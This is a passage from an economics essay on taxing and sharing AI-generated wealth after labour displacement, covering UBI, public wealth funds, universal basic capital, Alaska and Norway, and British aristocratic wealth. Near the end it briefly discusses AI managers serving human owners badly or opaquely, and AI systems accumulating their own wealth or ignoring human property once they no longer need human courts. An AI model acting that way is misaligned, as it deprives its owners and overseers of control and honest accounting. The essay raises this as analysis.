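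Taxes on capital can also keep it from being created. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that higher taxes on capital would weaken investment in AI infrastructure and research while China invests heavily. Many advanced firms pay for research out of past profits, and American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on it.

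Korinek and Lockwood agree with much of this objection, which is why they would tax consumption first. The objection counts against taxing chips and robots early, but much less against taxing spending or land. It is also weaker where the present tax is very low. Some American investments financed by borrowing are effectively subsidized, because firms can deduct both their interest and more wear and tear than has occurred. Ending the subsidy would probably reduce investment a little, but the government would no longer be paying companies to replace workers.

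### Whether wages will shrink enough to matter

ITIF argues more broadly that governments don't need new taxes at all, because labour's share of income won't fall far enough. American tax revenue is about $4.7 trillion, and labour's share is 57 percent. ITIF calculates that the share would have to fall to 52 percent after one year before revenue dropped below its current level. Because the economy keeps growing, the share would have to reach 21 percent by the tenth year. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

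The 21 percent figure depends on counting inflation as growth. ITIF's results imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which matches the American economy's growth over the past two decades only before adjusting for inflation. If real growth were 2 percent a year, revenue would buy less in year ten than at the start if the labour share had fallen to about 39 percent by then. That is still a huge fall, and AI that caused it would probably make the economy grow faster than 2 percent.

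ITIF's case would be stronger if its calculation included the tax that the government collects on income after it moves from labour to capital. ITIF puts the average tax rate on labour income at 17 percent, and Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15 percent on capital income from AI. On those figures, each dollar that moves from wages to capital costs the US Treasury about 2 cents. The two rates come from different methods, so the real gap could be wider, and it is probably much wider in countries that tax wages more heavily. But ITIF is likely to be right that American tax revenue won't collapse in dollar terms.

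Even an intact tax base might not raise enough revenue. American federal revenue is about 17 percent of GDP, and the government already spends more than that. In the extreme scenario for 2030, compensating cognitive workers would take another 9 percent of GDP, so federal revenue would have to rise by about half. Full displacement would cost far more, and most of that cost would be unfunded even if the tax base survived intact.

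ITIF would reply that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions, so nobody will need support on that scale. That history is good evidence about machines that left plenty of work for people, but it provides little evidence about AI that could do the new jobs too.

New taxes also take a long time to introduce. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists modern income tax, wealth taxes and VAT among the responses to earlier changes in the economy, and notes that some came late. The United States would have to create a VAT from scratch. If it waited for proof that the labour share had collapsed, the owners of capital would by then have more money, and probably more influence, to resist new taxes.

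Dynan and colleagues suggest passing laws now that take effect only if the economy changes. For instance, Congress could require the government to start buying company shares once capital's share of income passes a certain level. A consumption tax could work the same way. If ITIF is right, the tax would never start and investors would lose nothing. Otherwise, the law would already be in place, although a later Congress could repeal it before the first payment came due.

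## Choosing between cash, services, public funds and personal capital

Once a government has collected money for displaced workers, it has to decide what to give them. It could send a displaced bus driver a monthly cheque, provide her with free housing and medical care, hold shares for her in a public fund, or put the shares in her own name. All four could be worth the same to her this year, but they differ in who controls the machines that produce the income, and so in who could later end her support.

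### How much control each scheme gives people

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here includes robots that can do physical work.) The lowest is philanthropy, in which the owners of robots keep giving because they expect each other to. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on that.

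With a UBI, people get cash, and their only control over the machines comes from voting for politicians who can tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can also vote at company meetings. With universal basic capital (UBC), people own the shares themselves. People have the most control when they own machines fitted with a device that lets the owner shut down or even destroy the machine.

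| Scheme | What people receive | Who can take it away | If an AI company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners, by no longer giving | Gifts continue only if the owners wish |
| UBI | Cash | The legislature | The government may lose the taxes that pay for it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by state-owned shares | The legislature, by cutting the payout or spending the fund | The state keeps its shares and dividends |
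| UBC | Their own shares | A government that taxes or seizes them; people can also sell them | People keep their shares and dividends |
| UBC with off switches | Machines that they can stop | Anyone who seizes the machines or disables the switches | The switches don't affect new machines built elsewhere |

Shares protect people from a company's departure better than a tax does, but not completely. The new host country could tax the dividends or block them, and its courts would settle any dispute. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking also has exceptions. A public fund with a tenth of a company's votes may have more influence over it than 200 million small shareholders who never act together, especially if their shares carry no votes.

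The off switches are meant to replace the strike by letting their owners stop some of the machines. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in critical infrastructure would be very risky. As with a strike, a person who switches off her share of a data centre also loses her own income, and the company can send the work to another data centre unless thousands of people switch theirs off at once.

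A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little, because they are used to always being able to earn a wage. Spreading ownership widely may protect everyone, including people who would rather spend their cash, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, particularly in companies that don't sell shares to the public. They also take seriously the view that cash would be enough, since every developed country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly.

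Free public services give people no control over capital and less choice than cash. A driver with a right to a public flat can't take a cheaper flat and spend the difference on something else. But she can keep her home when rents rise, because the government bears the extra cost.

### How Alaska and Norway share their oil money

Alaska pays cash from a public fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives part of the state's oil and mineral revenue. The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $124,000 per resident. Each year the state can draw 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. It drew $3.8 billion in the budget year that ended in June.

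Most of this money pays for state services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 a person and cost $685.3 million (Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)), or 18 percent of that year's draw. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

Alaskan law still contains a dividend formula that would have paid each person roughly $3,800 in 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. The state stopped following it in 2016 under Governor Bill Walker, and the Alaska Supreme Court then ruled that the payments were not mandatory. The next governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed the full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and legislators rejected it every time (Sabbatini 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*). An early draft of the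 2026 budget included no dividend. A committee then voted 6–5 for more than $3,650, but most of the money would have had to come from a reserve that legislators can use only with a three-quarters majority. The legislature settled on $1,200.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend its accumulated earnings by a simple majority. They have kept the fund and cut the dividend, because the same money also pays for schools and other services. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest since payments began in 1982. In the last budget year, legislators also left out a transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal from inflation. But since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, so voters seem to have some influence over the amount.

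Norway spends its oil money on public services instead of paying it out to citizens. Its fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner per Norwegian, or $390,000 at the exchange rate of late 2025. A fiscal rule limits average withdrawals to the return the government expects after inflation. The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* proposes withdrawing 579.4 billion kroner, or roughly $10,000 a person. This is 2.8 percent of the fund and pays for more than a quarter of the national budget.

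A fund has to be enormous to support people who have no wages. Paying everyone $15,000 a year by withdrawing 5 percent of the fund annually requires $300,000 per person. Norway's fund has that much, but the country spends less than 3 percent of it a year so that it will last. Alaska's fund has less than half that amount per person after fifty years of saving.

### A simulation of basic income and subsidised saving

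Benzell and Ye simulated universal basic income and universal basic capital in a 17-region model of the world economy (*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, 2024). In their main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times faster than it otherwise would, and owners of capital receive 60 percent of GDP by 2060.

The modeled UBI pays $5,000 a year permanently. If the government funds it with income or consumption taxes, it makes the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans considerably better off and everyone else worse off, and lowers GDP by 2 to 3 percent by 2050. If the United States instead funds it by raising corporate tax while other countries do not, companies leave and every group ends up worse off.

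Their UBC is a savings scheme for workers aged 21 to 35, excluding the top 4 percent of earners. Eligible workers get $500 a year until 2030 and face a penalty for spending too much, which pushes each of them to save roughly $50,000 more. Low earners born between 1980 and 2009 gain. The scheme lowers GDP by 0.5 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, partly because it needs higher taxes and partly because people with more savings work less in middle age.

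The UBI looks better for low earners in this comparison, but it is also far more generous. It pays out $150,000 over 30 years, while the UBC gives each young worker a few thousand dollars and makes them save from their own wages. A driver who has already lost her job has no wages to save. The simulation therefore gives little reason to prefer cash to giving people shares outright.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

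In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The fund could invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the first money would come from, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

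OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that companies above a certain value should hand over 2.5 percent of their market value in shares every year. If the levy covered the AI companies in Bernie Sanders's bill, which are worth about $14 trillion, the fund would receive $350 billion of shares in the first year, or about $1,000 for each American. It would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 27.

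Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would take the half at once, through a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

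If AI companies reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, the commission would have to sell shares to fund the yearly 5 percent payout. Selling 5 percent of its shares each year would halve the public's stake in about 14 years, though the remaining shares could still be worth more than the original stake. The bill had no official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and was unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). Sanders will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

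Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, supports long-term payments only if AI greatly and permanently reduces the demand for labour. He mentions a UBI funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and capital accounts for everyone, but gives no amounts. His company, Anthropic (2026), wants to extend capital accounts to all working-age adults earlier, while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because small investments need many years to grow. It lists UBI and sovereign wealth funds only as possibilities for unemployment above any historical peak, and says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

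The accounts Anthropic wants to extend already exist for children. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for every American child born from 2025 through 2028. The accounts can hold only index funds, which spread the money across many companies. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. According to Fortune, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to add shares in AI companies to the accounts.

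Cannon (2026), a technology investor, proposes an adult version in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*. Cannon estimates that investing $1,000 for every adult in an index of technology shares would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if households with more than $500,000 of wealth were excluded. Over the past decade, $1,000 in such an index would have grown to about $6,700, but that took returns of 21 percent a year, which Cannon agrees nobody can count on. At 7 percent, it would have grown to about $2,000. Cannon also accepts that the gains won't replace a lost job.

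| Proposal | What people would get | Amount per person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Returns from a public fund | Not stated | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | An investment account, possibly with AI shares | Not stated | Company proposal |
| Sanders's bill | Cash and services from a public fund | About $1,000 a year | Before Congress, not passed |
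| Trump Accounts | An index-fund account for children born 2025–2028 | $1,000 once | Law |
| Cannon's Innovation Accounts | An account of technology shares for adults | $1,000 or $5,000 once | Published proposal |

All of these sums are far below a bus driver's pay. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American, and it would have to be nearly 15 times larger to pay everyone $15,000 a year.

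### What it would cost to buy workers out

A government could try to compensate a displaced worker with a single payment large enough to replace a working life's wages. The higher the interest rate, the smaller the payment needs to be. Invested at 5 percent, $15.37 pays $1 a year for 30 years before it runs out, while at 10 percent $9.43 is enough. Replacing the bus driver's $50,000 a year for 30 years therefore costs $769,000 at 5 percent and $471,000 at 10 percent.

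American workers earn about $17.6 trillion a year if their share is 60 percent of 2024 GDP. Replacing all of those earnings for 30 years would take $270 trillion up front if the money earned 5 percent interest. American households' total wealth, after debts, was roughly $170 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Reserve, so even taking all of it would leave the government $100 trillion short. At 10 percent interest the sum falls to $166 trillion, which is still 97 percent of household wealth. Workers already own some of that wealth, but most own too little for it to help much.

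A higher interest rate alone doesn't make the buyout affordable, because it also lowers the value of existing assets. A building that brings in $5,000 a year forever is worth $100,000 at 5 percent and $50,000 at 10 percent. If the rate doubled and assets earned no more than before, household wealth might fall to about $85 trillion, and the buyout would cost nearly twice that.

Higher rates help if they come from machines that earn more. Benzell and Ye expect this because AI makes companies want to invest more, while people save less because they expect to be richer. In their model, returns over the next three decades fall below 3 percent without AI and rise well above 3 percent with it. Under full displacement, owners of capital would also receive the 60 percent of national income that now goes to workers, which would support asset prices.

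The table assumes that household wealth grows as fast as the economy, with interest and growth both at 5 percent or both at 10 percent.

| Wages to replace for 30 years | Cost at 5% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's wages, bought out now | $270 trillion (159% of household wealth) | $166 trillion (97%) |
| Wages that grow 2% a year, bought out now | $347 trillion (204%) | $201 trillion (118%) |
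| Today's wages, bought out after ten years | $270 trillion (98%) | $166 trillion (38%) |
| Wages on the no-AI path, bought out after ten years | $423 trillion (153%) | $245 trillion (56%) |

A full buyout is unaffordable today under any of these assumptions. It becomes possible after ten years of very fast growth, but the owners of capital would still have to give up between 38 and 56 percent of everything. Waiting makes a buyout easier to afford, but workers may have little bargaining power by then.

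Buying a poverty floor is much more realistic. Paying everyone $15,000 a year for 30 years would cost $78 trillion now at 5 percent interest, or 46 percent of household wealth. After ten years at 10 percent interest, it would cost $48 trillion, or 11 percent of household wealth. An annual levy of 2.5 percent, like Altman's but on all wealth, would transfer 22 percent of wealth in ten years. That would be more than enough to fund the floor, but not enough to replace today's wages.

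### Bad investments and early sales

A person who receives capital instead of a monthly cheque also takes on the risk that the capital will lose value. If AI share prices halved, Sanders's dividend would fall from about $1,000 to $500. His office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. But the fund would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of the losses, and people who relied on the dividend would lose income.

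A good argument for holding AI shares anyway is that they should pay most when a displaced driver has lost most. This works only if the profits from replacing her go to the companies whose shares she owns. Growiec and colleagues expect income to move from AI software to physical machines in the long run, and competition could also pass the gains to customers. For that reason, OpenAI's mix of AI companies and other firms would be safer than Cannon's technology index. Sanders's bill covers data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI services, but nothing outside the industry.

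People may also sell their shares too early, as many of Japan's samurai did with their bonds. Displaced workers could face the same pressure to sell. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* warns that long spells without work would force families to draw on their savings and retirement accounts. If many people sold during the same slump, they would get low prices, and those who still had money would buy the shares.

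A government can forbid people from selling their shares, but then a driver who needs $10,000 to retrain can't use her own money. Anthropic would allow withdrawals for retraining, moving house and similar costs. Another option is to let people spend only the dividends, which makes UBC much like a UBI for the recipient, though she would still have a vote at the company's meetings and a legal claim on its profits. Preventing early sales also means preventing people from borrowing against future payments, a restriction that Trammell and Ho point out might be necessary for a UBI too.

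### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns half of an AI company has more power over it, but also more to lose from restraining it. If a proposed safety rule would lower the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's dividend would fall by about $100 a year. A politician who supported the rule would have to explain the smaller dividend to voters.

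American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* criticises the bill on similar grounds, arguing that government board seats would create perverse incentives. Sanders sees the seats as a way to slow AI down when necessary, and the bill requires the commission to promote public safety and worker welfare. But the commission also has to keep the fund financially sound, and these aims will sometimes conflict.

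Personal accounts don't remove the conflict of interest, since 200 million voters with AI shares would also lose money from a rule that cut AI companies' profits. Taxes don't remove it either, because a government that takes 21 percent of a company's profits already gains when the company does well. The conflict gets stronger as the public's stake grows and as people come to depend on the income. Norway largely avoids it by investing its fund abroad, in thousands of companies it doesn't regulate. The United States could also spread its investments widely, but it would still regulate most of the leading AI companies, because they are American.

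Taking half of a company could also discourage founders from starting new ones in the United States. Critics who spoke to The Center Square expect AI companies to leave the country. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that moved would still owe the tax if Americans went on managing it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. That makes the tax hard for existing companies to escape, but it does much less to keep a founder from starting abroad to avoid losing half of the company when sales reach $200 million. A smaller annual levy, like Altman's, would give that founder less reason to go abroad, but it would take decades to build up the same public stake.

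## Testing whether human ownership of AI capital would last

Proposals to spread ownership of AI are popular. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Schena 2026). But shares protect a displaced worker only if they keep paying her for decades after there is no longer demand for her work.

The hopeful view is that displaced workers could live as retired people do now. A retired bus driver no longer earns wages and couldn't defend her savings by force, yet she receives her pension every month. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, gives the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who lost rank to industrialists but could still gain from industrial growth. Humans could likewise get richer every year while owning a shrinking share of the economy. Millidge draws the opposite lesson from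 the aristocrats because they lost their dominance.

### How Britain's landed families fared

Britain's landowners faced a long farming depression from the 1870s, and farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value by the early twentieth century. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, examined valuations of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died. They found no link between the peers' wealth and the price of farmland. After inflation, peers' fortunes kept growing while land prices fell. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money into other investments, although the records give only totals, not what each peer owned.

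Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* shows how a less wealthy family moved money from land into stocks and bonds. In 1873 the Strodes of Devon received £2,726 a year in rent, about 3 percent of Rothery's estimate of their land's value. Laws passed in 1882 and 1890 made it easier to sell estates restricted by family settlements. In 1919 the Strodes auctioned land with a reserve price of about £43,000, and most of the buyers were farmers. Six months later George Strode asked his broker to invest £22,000 in eleven kinds of stocks and bonds. Most of it went into Australian government bonds paying 3.5 to 5 percent, and he later objected to some rubber shares as too speculative.

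The Strodes could do this without any talent for industry, since they needed only a broker and a good time to sell. Many other landowners sold too. The usual estimate, which some historians dispute, is that about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921. The 250 landowners Rothery studied in three counties left an average of about £78,000 each in personal wealth, and the overall level held up through the farming depression. But most of these records leave out land held in family settlements, so selling such land and taking the proceeds out of the settlement could raise a family's recorded wealth even if its total wealth had not grown.

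Peers' wealth began to fall only after the First World War. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40 percent in 1920, and it reached 80 percent by 1950. An article in The Conversation reports that peers' average wealth, in today's money, fell from over £20 million early in the twentieth century to about £5 million. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline later, from the Second World War, and finds signs of recovery in the 1980s. The true fall was probably smaller, because high taxes encouraged families to use trusts and gifts, which do not appear in the records.

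Other rich people lost ground as well. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton found that peers' fortunes followed this decline, and that in most years the average peer was still several times richer than the average member of the top 1 percent. Clark and Cummins, who tracked English families with rare surnames, found that people's wealth was still correlated with that of their ancestors five generations earlier. On their estimates, a family ten times as rich as the average would typically be about five times as rich as the average after one generation and one and a half times as rich after five.

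Barnett's example therefore holds up well for the decades before 1914, when peers got richer as Britain industrialised. It holds up less well after that, because their wealth fell in absolute terms too. Taxes explain much of the fall, and industrialists did not cause it by running better businesses. Courts protected the peers' estates from thieves and rivals, but did not protect them from taxes passed by Parliament. This suggests that a passive owner may be at more risk from a change of government policy than from a change of technology.

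### Who owns the capital now

Unlike peers, who started with estates, most bus drivers would enter an AI economy with very little. Humans would still own the machines if one person owned all of them, so human ownership alone would not determine how a displaced driver would live. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give figures for who owned American public stock in 2023. The last column of the table shows what each group would receive if companies paid out an average of $1,000 per American.

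| Americans, by wealth | Share of public stock | Average payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $54,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $4,300 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $150 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $20 |

About 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults worldwide owned 76 percent of the world's wealth and the poorest half owned 2 percent.

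Workplace pensions, which statistics on stock ownership often count separately, spread ownership a little more widely. American retirement assets came to about $44 trillion at the end of 2024, or roughly $130,000 per American, according to the Investment Company Institute. But they are very unevenly spread, and much of the money is in bonds. A driver whose employer promised her a fixed pension also gains nothing when the pension fund's shares rise. And the fund's managers usually cast its votes at company meetings, so she has no say in how those companies are run.

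About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes. Owning a home protects a displaced driver from rising rents, but it pays her no income, and Trammell and Patel think ordinary houses will gain very little value from automation. They point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, which a robot factory doesn't need.

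To live on capital indefinitely, a person needs enough of it for the returns to cover her spending. A driver who spends $50,000 a year needs $1 million if her investments return 5 percent, $500,000 at 10 percent and $167,000 at 30 percent. With savings of $100,000 and a return of 10 percent, she would run out of money in the third year. Very high returns would let many more people live on their capital, but only if they still had their savings when returns rose.

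### How shares of wealth drift apart

People above that line could still lose ground to richer owners. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each new piece earned less and workers' wages rose. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would remove this limit. Returns could then stay high however much capital people accumulated, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital.

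Inequality would not have to keep growing even then. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, each person's share would stay the same. Trammell and Patel suppose that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people don't all save the same fraction, and small differences in saving add up to large differences in wealth over time.

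Suppose a small owner has $1 million and spends 4 percent of her wealth each year, after the year's returns have come in, while everyone else reinvests everything. Her share of total wealth shrinks by about 4 percent a year, so it halves in about 17 years (0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). This is true whatever the return on capital, though the return determines whether she gets richer or poorer in dollars.

| Yearly return | Her wealth after 17 years | Wealth of an owner who spent nothing | Her share of total wealth |
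|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.83 million | $1.65 million | Half of what it was |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $5.1 million | Half of what it was |
| 30% | $43 million | $87 million | Half of what it was |

Her wealth grows as long as the return is at least slightly above 4 percent. At 10 percent, her yearly spending rises from $44,000 to $111,000 over the 17 years, so she is much better off than when she started. After a century, her share of total wealth would be less than 2 percent of what it was at the start, but she or her heirs would have about $230 million. The smaller share would hurt them only if richer owners bid up the price of something they need, such as land, or used their wealth to change the laws that protect hers.

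Rich people may also earn higher returns. Many of the fastest-growing companies sell no shares to the public, and private companies' portion of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If large investors earned 12 percent a year and small ones 10 percent, a small investor's wealth would halve relative to a large investor's in about 38 years, even if both reinvested everything. In the past, new entrepreneurs regularly overtook old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems owned by people who already have capital do the work of entrepreneurs. A family that spent its fortune could then no longer earn another by working.

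If wealth at the transition matters so much, people have a reason to start saving now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where AI takes over all labour and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth on the day this happens. The share is proportional to wealth in the main version and to the square of wealth in a harsher one, so a household with a tenth of another's wealth gets a tenth as much AI labour in the first and a hundredth as much in the second. Households compete to own more capital before that day, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, from about 3 percent without the competition. They all consume less, but none gains an advantage because the others are saving too.

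Maresca assumes the rule that links wealth to AI labour without explaining how that rule would come about, so the interest rates are an illustration, not a forecast. Even if the rates were accurate, telling workers to save before they are displaced would be poor advice, because those most at risk usually have the least to save.

A consumption tax whose revenue is shared equally would give everyone an income without discouraging investment. Trammell and Patel agree, but add that it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming ever more concentrated, because the tax takes the same proportion of everyone's spending. They would tax capital, at higher rates for larger fortunes, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving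 less than other capital taxes would. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring very rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, and perhaps stopping poor people from spending too much of theirs.

### Machines that go out of date, and taxes that fall on workers

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both that capital will take all income and that taxing it would help workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht points out that people invest in a machine only if the return covers its loss of value and rewards them for waiting. AI chips might lose 30 percent of their value in a year, mostly because newer chips outperform them. If savers want another 3 percent, a new machine must earn 33 percent a year to be worth building. Labour's share of income could shrink to nothing while human work is still worth something only if every additional machine earned that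 much, however many already existed. Otherwise investment slows and capital's share stops rising, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent.

This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but it offers workers limited comfort. If capital's share stopped at 80 percent, labour's would still have fallen from 60 percent to 20. Obsolescence also lowers the value of last year's chips, but it happens because this year's do more for the same money, which makes buying new ones more attractive.

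Fast depreciation is a danger for a passive owner, though. A field the Strodes owned in 1873 was still there in 1919, but $100 of chips losing 30 percent of their value a year would be worth about $17 after five years. Someone who owned chips directly and spent all the income from them would soon own almost nothing. Shareholders depend on the company's managers replacing the machines in time, and on the company not losing customers to a rival with newer ones.

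Albrecht's objection to capital taxes is stronger. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax, and the government introduces a 50 percent tax on returns. Investors will build only machines that earn at least 8 percent before tax. With fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall until savers earn 4 percent again. In the standard model, wages eventually fall by more than the tax collects, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. Charging the same tax in every country stops capital from moving abroad to avoid it, but people can still save less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment the tax prevents.

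Albrecht's argument applies while most people still earn wages. Under full displacement there are hardly any wages left to lose, and the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but think limiting inequality is worth slower growth. Albrecht's argument therefore mainly strengthens the case for taxing consumption first and machines later.

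### Whether passive owners would keep control

Millidge thinks humans could lose most of their share even if they spent very little. He argues that the most valuable kind of capital changes during an economic revolution. Land was the main form of wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the growth then went to factories, railways and other new businesses. AI could create new kinds of capital too, and today's owners may not recognise them or be able to buy them. Founders with rare skills can also keep much of the gain, because they have many investors to choose from.

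The share of new wealth that goes to newcomers matters a great deal because their gains compound. Suppose the economy doubles eight times, and newcomers take half of the new wealth each time. The original owners' share falls by a quarter with every doubling, so they end up with 10 percent of the total, though they are nearly 26 times as rich as when they started. If newcomers take only 1 percent of the new wealth, the original owners still have 96 percent at the end. Millidge guesses that incumbents have historically kept less than half of new wealth.

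Index funds are the obvious answer to this, because an investor who holds a little of every listed company doesn't need to know which one will succeed, just as George Strode didn't need to know how to run an electricity company. Millidge replies that the fastest growth often happens before a company is listed, when ordinary investors can't buy in. Judging by Trammell and Patel's figure of 19 percent for private companies, this problem is growing but still limited. Index investors also hold indirect stakes in some private companies, such as OpenAI through Microsoft. If the largest AI companies listed their shares early, index investors would miss much less of their growth.

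Millidge also argues that shareholders have little control over companies they nominally own. Managers know far more about the business, and a shareholder with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would widen this gap by working faster and in ways that owners might not understand. They could pay themselves generously or reinvest everything, and the owners might not be able to tell whether this was good business. One reader of Millidge's essay replied that AI systems that faithfully served their owners would remove most of this problem, just as aristocrats would hardly have lost their position if much of the industrial workforce had been devoted to keeping them rich.

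That reply depends on solving a hard technical problem, but the law gives some protection even without a full solution. Individuals today are far weaker than everyone around them combined, yet they keep their property because other people have an interest in a system that protects it. AI systems might have the same interest if they also relied on contracts and property rights. They would have less reason to respect human property if they could protect their own without human courts. Millidge's argument assumes that the whole transition stays peaceful. Constitutional protections can strengthen an owner's claim only if somebody enforces them.

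### Property held by AI systems

When existing owners lose wealth to newcomers, it matters much less to humanity as a whole if the newcomers are human. If a 25-year-old founder overtakes an old family, people still own everything. Total human ownership shrinks only if AI systems can keep wealth for themselves, which is why Millidge wants to prevent the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and earn enough to cover their own costs.

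*How to Count AIs*, a paper by legal scholars, proposes something in between, in the form of "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. Such a company could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Its owner would first give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which would prove that an action came from the company. The manager could then give other AI systems limited permission to act, such as allowing one to buy electricity but not to sell the company's computers.

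The proposal is meant to make AI systems answerable for harm. If an AI agent defrauds someone, a court can trace the fraud to a company and take its assets. According to the proposal, AI managers would probably guard those assets carefully, because an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve any goal. Companies whose managers wasted their assets would run out of money and disappear.

Under this arrangement, humans would still legally own all property, and a government could still find a person to tax. But the incentive that makes the managers careful could also make them reluctant to pay dividends, since they can't use money they have paid out to human owners. Competition would favour companies that reinvested more, as it favours owners who spend nothing in the 17-year example. A human could therefore own a very valuable company and receive very little from it.

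If the owner could take back the certificate, appoint another manager or sell the company for cash, her ownership would be worth roughly what an ordinary share is worth today. A law could guarantee those powers and require a minimum dividend, but she would still have to notice, perhaps with the help of another AI system, that the manager was serving her badly, and then find a court that would act on her complaint.

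## Judging how far the vote protects people who no longer work

A bus driver who owns no shares can still vote to tax the people who do. Most groups that lost their livelihoods in the past could not vote. When the handloom weavers asked Parliament for help, fewer than one British man in ten had a vote. Today about 60 percent of American adults have a paid job, so if AI took the work of one in five of them, adults without jobs would become a majority. Many of them would be pensioners, students or stay-at-home parents with other concerns, but no displaced group in the historical cases came close to those numbers.

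### How a majority could vote itself an income

Economists usually explain redistribution in a democracy with a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981. The government taxes all income at one rate and gives everyone an equal share of the proceeds. A few very high incomes pull the average above what the typical voter earns, so the typical voter gets back more than she pays. The voter with the middle income decides the rate, because any other rate would lose to hers in a majority vote. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, write a voter's income after tax and transfers as:

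Final income = (1 − tax rate) × own income + (tax rate − waste) × average income

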